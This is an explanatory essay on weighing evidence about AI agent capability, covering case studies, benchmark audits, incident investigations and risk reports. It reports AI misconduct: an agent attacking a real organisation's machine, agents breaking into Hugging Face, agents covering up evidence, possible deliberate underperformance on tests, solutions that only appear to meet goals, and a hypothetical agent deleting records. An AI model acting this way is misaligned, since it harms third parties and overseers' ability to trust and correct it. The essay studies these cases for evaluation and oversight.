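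*Bun's problem may be developing in the open* (2026), a critical post published three days after the merge, argues that the agents had completed only the first stage of a rewrite, a mechanical translation, and that the harder work of turning it into good, maintainable Rust was still to come. Sumner agrees about the facts, since he had asked for a close copy that his team would improve later. The critic adds that most coding models could probably do something similar if they had a large test suite to check their work against. If so, the port is good evidence that agents can translate a big program when they can check their work constantly, but weaker evidence that they could design one.

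GitHub's engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two, and Sumner estimated that his would have taken three engineers about a year. These are guesses by people who know the code well, but nobody timed the work. Even if they are right, we can't convert them into a time horizon of a year or more. Dozens of agents shared the Bun project, and much of the work was translating files or fixing errors that they could divide among themselves.

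### A proof that anyone can check

Tests can't examine everything a program might do, which is how 19 regressions got past a million checks. A machine-checked proof is more conclusive. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem means that when computers answer a yes-or-no question by reading pieces of a body of data, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads than a classical one on most random inputs.

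Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has verified the proof, so nobody has to trust the company, the model or a transcript to know that the argument is valid. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original conjecture, but a statement is far easier to read than a proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have also read and understood the proof.

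This result avoids two of the main problems with benchmark scores, because the system had no published proof to copy and no lenient scoring rule to exploit. But the certificate is evidence about the proof, not about how the system found it. The certificate would look the same if someone had supplied the key idea on the second day, or if the company had tried fifty other conjectures first. "The third day" is also elapsed time, which could include many separate failed attempts. We need the record of the run to judge how much connected work the system did and how much of that work was its own.

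### Whether the agent or its supervisor solved the problem

Social scientists often have only one case to study, such as the outbreak of a particular war. In a method called process tracing, they work out what each possible explanation implies about the sequence of events and then look for those events in the record. Two of their tests, both named by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, are useful here.

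In a hoop test, we look for evidence that we would almost certainly find if an explanation were true. For example, someone who committed a robbery in London must have been there that day. Finding that a suspect was elsewhere rules him out, but finding that he was in London proves little, because millions of other people were too. In a smoking-gun test, we look for evidence that we would hardly ever find unless the explanation were true. Catching the suspect with the stolen money counts strongly against him, but not finding it on him does little to clear him, because he could have hidden it.

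The likelihood ratio that we used for repeated runs can express the difference, as in this invented example.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if true | Chance if false | Ratio if we find it | Ratio if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.7 |

Failing the hoop test cuts the odds of the explanation against the alternative to a tenth, while passing it less than doubles them. In the smoking-gun test, finding the evidence changes the odds a lot, and not finding it changes them only a little.

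Carlini writes that all 16 agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, and that he then built the comparison against GCC that let them divide the work. The claim that the agents got past this obstacle themselves therefore fails a hoop test, because if it were true, the record should show an agent coming up with the comparison or another way to divide the work. His account is fairly credible on this point, since an Anthropic researcher has little reason to understate what Anthropic's model did. The agents deserve credit for finding and fixing the compiler's bugs, but not for working out how to share that work.

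The App Store run offers strong evidence that the agent solved a problem itself. When the agent couldn't find its credentials, a team member suggested that it use the ones it already had and deal with the two-factor login. The agent searched its notes, discovered that a key for Apple's system was still stored on the machine, and used that instead, so it never had to log in. If the team member had solved the problem, we would expect the agent to have followed the suggestion rather than use a different method that worked.

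This evidence supports only the narrow claim that the agent found the solution after a person got it working again. The log shows that the agent asked the person first, so it did not recover without help. The finished app would look the same whoever had found the solution, so we can divide the credit this precisely only because the researchers recorded who suggested what, and when.

Sometimes researchers can also run a task with and without a supervisor. In their survey of earlier open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both failed, producing solutions that only appeared to meet the goal. Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it. This comparison is better evidence than the logs that Claude Code needed help, though the logs might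 show which suggestions helped.

### Small samples, chosen successes and interested authors

A sample of one leaves the success rate unknown and makes it hard to compare models. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because the difference between two runs of one agent may be larger than the difference between two agents. Exact repetition is also difficult when the task involves the live internet. Apple may change its forms, for example. Published logs let other people check the analysis, but a future agent could also read them before making its own attempt.

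A case study can still be roughly repeated with different models. Carlini has given the compiler project to each generation of the Claude 4 series. The early Opus models could barely produce a working compiler, Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. These results don't give us a success rate for any of the models, but together they are much better evidence of progress than the Opus 4.6 result alone.

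People also choose which projects to attempt and which to publish. All these engineers picked work that they could check well, which is probably no coincidence. When an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to recreate Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, for about $1,100, the result covered 94% of its functions, but the project relied heavily on existing tests and another tool. A company that tried ten projects and wrote only about the best one would seriously mislead readers, even if every detail were true. The CRUX research study is useful partly because the team published two clear failures.

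The researchers' interests are another reason for caution. Carlini and Sumner both work for Anthropic and used its models. Sumner discloses this at the top of his post, and both describe their projects' faults in detail, which makes their accounts more convincing. Some other reports give much less detail. An OpenAI employee described a 25-hour run in which Codex wrote 35,000 lines of code for a design tool, but according to Kapoor and colleagues, the report contains no serious analysis of what the tool could and couldn't do.

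Critics have interests too. Andrew Kelley, who replied to Sumner the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), created Zig, the language that Bun was abandoning. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, so we might expect them to look for the failures they found. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, collected predictions beforehand and released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public. Some of those collaborators still interpret the failures differently, for example as mistakes in reasoning rather than a lack of creativity.

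Separating the person's contribution from the agent's is harder, because the help that blurs them also makes the method useful. Clearing a login problem lets researchers see what the agent could do next, but a person who designs the right test may have done the most difficult part of the project. In his note on *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Willison calls the port an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering, and the trial run, the reviewing agents and the repeated corrections were Sumner's ideas. Another engineer with the same model and budget might have got a much worse result.

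Kapoor and colleagues reply to these objections mainly by arguing that a best case can be useful even if it isn't typical. Something that an agent can do today only with a large budget, a skilled supervisor and some luck may soon become common, and institutions need time to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because a spammer would have to spend eight hours and $50 on setup only once and could then submit many apps. Carlini gives the same reason for his compiler project. He wants to know what models can barely do now so that he can prepare for what they will later do reliably.

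This is a good argument for taking single successes seriously, but it assumes that rare successes become routine. The falling cost of AI and the improvement between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on Carlini's compiler support that assumption, but Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much more slowly than capability, so the change could take a long time. How much a delay matters depends on the decision. Apple loses little if it prepares for a flood of automated submissions a year too early, but a firm could lose a great deal if it dismisses its engineers because an agent once completed a large project under an expert who spent 11 days correcting it.

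## Standards for judging a claim about agent capability

"AI agents can migrate databases" is too vague for anyone to test. A complete capability claim specifies the model and scaffold, the budget, the human help, the environment, the kind and length of task, and the probability of success. For a firm that needs to move its customer records, it might read:

> In about 60% of runs (12 of 20, with a 95% interval of 39% to 78%), model M in scaffold S completes a migration that would take an engineer about three days. The agent has $500 per run, gets no human help after the start, and works on a copy of the firm's systems that nobody else is changing.

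Leaving out any part changes the claim. If it omits the model and scaffold, it also covers agents that nobody tested, including the same model in a scaffold that loses its notes overnight. If it omits the budget, a reader can't tell whether $50 would be enough or how much a success costs. If every run uses its full $500, the 20 runs cost $10,000, or about $833 for each finished migration. If the claim omits human help, the 12 successes might include some in which an engineer fixed the hardest fault.

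The environment matters because the agent's job is harder than in the test if a firm's customers edit their records during the move. Without the kind and length of task, "succeeds 60% of the time" could refer to a one-hour import or a six-month redesign. Without the probability, the claim is only that the agent can do the task, which is true whether it succeeded in one run of 20 or all 20. Whoever makes the claim should publish the full version somewhere, even if it doesn't fit in a headline, because readers can't work out a missing condition from the result.

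### Which evidence supports which claim

The table rates how well each kind of evidence can support six common claims, assuming that people have collected it carefully.

| Claim | Benchmark | Incident | Case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has happened once | Strong, if someone has checked that the run did the task as intended | Strong, if records confirm the event and who did each step | Strong, because the transcript shows how the agent did it |
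| It succeeds reliably | Strong for the tasks tested, because evaluators count successes and attempts | Weak, because most uneventful runs go unreported | Weak, because a few runs leave the success rate very uncertain |
| It works unaided | Strong, because nobody helps during the runs, though the setup may remove obstacles | Varies, because people may have helped without recording it | Strong, if researchers record every intervention |
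| It generalises to other work | Weak, unless the tasks are varied and resemble that work | Weak, because the event happened in one set of circumstances | Weak, because one project may be unusually suitable |
| It is improving | Strong, if old and new models get the same tasks and conditions | Weak, because use, monitoring and disclosure also change | Moderate, if researchers repeat the project with each new model |
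| It cannot yet do it | Moderate, if agents fail repeatedly with strong elicitation | Very weak, because an agent may not have tried or nobody may have noticed | Moderate, if researchers remove incidental obstacles and the agent still fails |

Further research can change these ratings. If investigators rerun an incident 20 times, for example, they effectively turn it into a small benchmark, which can support a claim about reliability. Generalisation is harder to establish because each kind of evidence covers only the work that someone happened to test or notice. The best support would be successes on several very different projects, including some chosen without regard to whether agents were likely to do well at them.

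### Why "cannot yet" needs the strongest test

One success can show that an agent can do a task, but to show that it can't yet do it, researchers have to consider all the conditions people could realistically provide, including better scaffolds, larger budgets and expert help. They can't test them all, so they should use the strongest elicitation they can manage and read the transcripts to find out what stopped the agent. For example, an agent that ran out of money might succeed with more, but one that stopped with half its budget unspent probably needs something else.

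A long series of failures can also be weaker evidence of inability than it looks. An agent with a true success rate of 9.5% would still fail 30 out of 30 attempts about one time in 20. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts with such an agent would have an 86% chance of at least one success.

Much of the case that current models are safe rests on claims about what they cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, starts its argument about misaligned models by claiming they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were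 limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An invented calculation shows how much can depend on limited capability. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model is able to cause it, that the model tries, and that the safeguards fail:

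P(catastrophe) = P(able) · P(tries, if able) · P(safeguards fail, if it tries).

If these probabilities are 2%, 10% and 20%, their product is 0.04%. If a new model is 90% likely to be able to cause a catastrophe and the other two probabilities stay the same, the product is 1.8%, or 45 times as high. As long as models are probably unable to cause a catastrophe, the product stays low even if people have badly misjudged the other two.

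METR had relied on limited capability before, for Claude Opus 4, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR based its confidence about Opus 4.6 partly on weeks of deployment without major incidents or dramatic demonstrations of capability. That record is some evidence, because many users try to get the most out of a new model, but few would test whether it can secretly sabotage its developer's research.

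It is becoming harder to show that an agent can't do something. A security blogger's reading of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and that its best task-based evaluations for automated research had saturated. A test that a model nearly always passes can't show what the model is unable to do. Anthropic itself says that one limitation of its argument is that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

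In May, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but METR based this on later evidence of the model's limits and considered Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. By November, METR had far more access and was assessing newer models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

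### Standards for case studies

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations:

1. State what ability the study measures and what would follow from a success. Reactions to Carlini's compiler were polarised partly because some people judged it as a test of sustained work and others as a finished product.
2. Let people deal with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they step in.
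3. Analyse the logs closely and publish them. A long project's transcripts can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so one team is likely to miss things.
4. Monitor the agent in real time as well. In a project called AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.
5. Do dry runs first, so that faults in the setup don't spoil the main run.
6. Report the cost, so that readers can judge whether a larger budget would have helped.

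Kapoor and colleagues found in their survey that almost every published evaluation lacked at least one essential element, such as a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs or a report of cost alongside capability. Where researchers can afford more runs, they also suggest reporting the success rate per dollar or the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Even a team that can afford only one run should say how many other projects it tried and did not publish.

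### Standards for benchmarks

People who publish a benchmark score should give the number of runs, a confidence interval and the budget for each run, and have someone audit the scoring. The audit can be fairly small. If auditors read 60 passing runs chosen at random and find that all of them did the task as intended, the share of misleading passes is probably below about 5%. Auditors can find a serious problem by reading far fewer runs. On the science benchmark where 67% of passing runs were misleading, five passing runs chosen at random would have included at least one misleading run 99.6% of the time. Auditors should also read some failures, to find broken tasks and agents that ran out of money.

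The confidence interval should reflect the number of tasks as well as the number of runs. Six runs on each of 20 tasks give 120 results, but if the agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the others, the 120 results are little better than 20 for predicting how it would do on new tasks. Agents often do better when they can spend more money, so a score that is still rising at the largest budget tested is best read as a minimum.

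Some developers now recommend similar standards. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. The advice is for safety evaluations, where even the arrangement of multiple-choice answers can change a score, but it applies equally well to capability tests.

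### Standards for incidents

An incident needs the most reconstruction because nobody set out to measure anything. Investigators should start with a timeline verified against logs the agent couldn't alter. METR's *Updates* summarises an October post arguing that agents are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and that companies should therefore protect their recording tools as security-critical infrastructure. An incident report should also give the number of runs in which the event could have happened, the models involved and the safeguards in force.

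The report should describe what people and the environment contributed. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes the January incident that Anthropic found late. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made a cybersecurity exercise impossible, then tried and failed eight times to quit. A misconfigured test environment had given it internet access, and it attacked a real organisation's machine, which it appeared to believe was part of the exercise. The environment contributed the access and a reason to look elsewhere, but the agent carried out the attack.

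An incident report can easily emphasise only the misconfiguration or only the agent's attack. A report that mentions only the misconfiguration hides what the agent did, and readers may overestimate what the agent overcame if they hear only about the attack. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a critic who complained about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

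Investigators also need to estimate how long the chain of steps would have taken a skilled person. They should exclude waiting and any dead ends such a person would have avoided. But they should not assume the person already knows the steps, because the chain can look short once someone has written it down. Timing several people on a copy of the system would be better, provided they hadn't read about the incident.

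Reruns under controlled conditions can then give a success rate. Investigators can restart the agent from the beginning and from several later points to see which step is hardest. If it succeeds in nine of ten runs from the halfway point but none of ten from the start, the original success probably depended on an early step that the agent rarely manages.

Questioning the model afterwards is a poor substitute for reruns. SC Media reports that when Anthropic asked the model about the machine in the January incident, 79% of its answers described a target built for the exercise, and the rest described a real machine that was still part of the exercise. These answers may help explain why the agent attacked, but they don't show how often it would get into the machine.

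### Independent investigations after incidents

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

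The investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for causes, such as training runs that had rewarded similar behaviour, and ask whether the company's planned fixes would address them. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

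For this work, researchers would need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts or test environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Its proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, is mainly about propensities, but the same access would help answer questions about capability, because researchers could rerun a model to see how often it succeeds as well as how often it misbehaves.

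OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident fell well short of this because the outside researchers couldn't rerun the main model. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI also limited the investigation to one week of events, although its own report covered two months. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

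Anthropic went further in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can also say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks this was justified. OpenAI has promised a similar approach.

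Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and those at the lowest level still need its permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that these arrangements are voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine. It also reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, already a business partner, as an evaluator and will pay it directly. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that people who do this work inside a lab should not have other significant business with that lab.

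Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to be present throughout a model's development. Tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is correct. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams call instead for a US agency that can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. They say no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

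### "An agent left alone for 60 hours migrated a company's records and then destroyed them"

Suppose this sentence appears in a news story. The table lists questions a reader could ask, with invented answers from two companies, either of which could be the one in the story.

| Question | Answers from a wholesaler | Answers from a travel agency |
|---|---|---|
| What confirms the account? | Server logs and a full transcript | The agent's closing message, quoted by the owner |
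| What was the agent doing for 60 hours? | 52 hours of active work | 3 hours of active work and 57 hours of waiting for exports |
| Did later steps depend on earlier ones? | Yes. It designed a new record format and revised it twice when checks failed | Hardly. It ran one import script on 400 unrelated tables |
| How long would an engineer need? | About ten working days | About half a day |
| Had the migration worked before the deletion? | Yes. A backup from an hour earlier passes every check | Nobody knows, because no copy survives |
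| Did anyone help? | Nobody, after the initial setup | An engineer restarted it four times and told it which field was causing errors |
| How did it destroy the records? | With one command that it had permission to use | With one command that it had permission to use |
| Which model, scaffold and budget? | All published, with a budget of $900 | Not disclosed |
| How many attempts were there? | One, followed by ten reruns on a restored copy | The supplier has 3,000 customers, and only this case became news |
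| What happened in the reruns? | The agent completed the migration in seven, then deleted the records in two of those | There were none |

The wholesaler's answers support a nearly complete capability claim. With $900 and no human help, this model in this scaffold can complete a migration that would take an engineer ten working days. It succeeds in about 70% of runs on a copy of the wholesaler's systems, with a 95% interval of 40% to 89%. The 70% excludes the original run, because people chose to investigate that run after seeing what happened. An employer would be more interested in how often the agent finished the job and left the records intact, which it did in five of the ten reruns.

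If the owner's account is accurate, the travel agency's answers show only that an agent with permission to delete records did so once, not that it completed any long task. The agent may have done up to half a day of an engineer's work, but the engineer helped, and nobody knows whether the result was correct. The words "left alone" in the story were also wrong.

Each agent deleted the records with a single command, but only the wholesaler had a backup. The verdicts on the agents' capability differ because there is different evidence about their work before the deletion and about reruns. If the wholesaler had kept the backup but done no reruns, we would know that its agent had completed a ten-day migration once, but not how often it would succeed. With neither a backup nor reruns, we would know only that the agent had attempted the migration.

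### Costs and disagreements

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence, including customer privacy and system security. But secrecy can mislead the public even when everything a company publishes is true. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that experts have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Companies could often publish more than they do without revealing much. For example, the range "between 20,000 and 40,000 runs" would let readers calculate a rate to within a factor of two.

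Reruns can be expensive. Ten reruns at $20,000 each, the price of Carlini's compiler project, would cost $200,000, and seven successes would still leave an interval of 40% to 89% for the success rate. Forty runs with 28 successes would narrow it to between 55% and 82%, but would cost $800,000. Restarting the agent at the few steps that seem hardest would be much cheaper, though it wouldn't measure how often the agent completes the whole task. Waiting for prices to fall would also save money, but the reruns would only be possible if the company keeps the model in a form investigators can run.

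Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own models may do so more often than it believes. Kapoor and colleagues told their App Store agent about the test partly because they thought concealment was becoming impractical. An agent's success still counts if it knew about the test, but its failure is weaker evidence for "cannot yet" because it may have failed on purpose. Evaluators can look for large gaps between a model's test results and its ordinary work, but they would miss an ability that the model hides in both.

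People also disagree about whether to act before the evidence meets these standards. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, warned Apple after a single success. How much evidence someone needs depends on what a mistake would cost. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability p that it will be needed satisfies

p · L > C.

Suppose losing its records cost the travel agency $1 million, and restricting the agent's permissions would have cost $2,000. The restriction would have been worth it if the chance of such a loss was above 0.2%, so even an unconfirmed story about another firm might be reason enough. With the same $1 million at stake, letting the agent do a migration to save $10,000 of an engineer's time would make sense only if the chance of losing the records was below 1%, but the wholesaler's agent deleted records in two of ten reruns.
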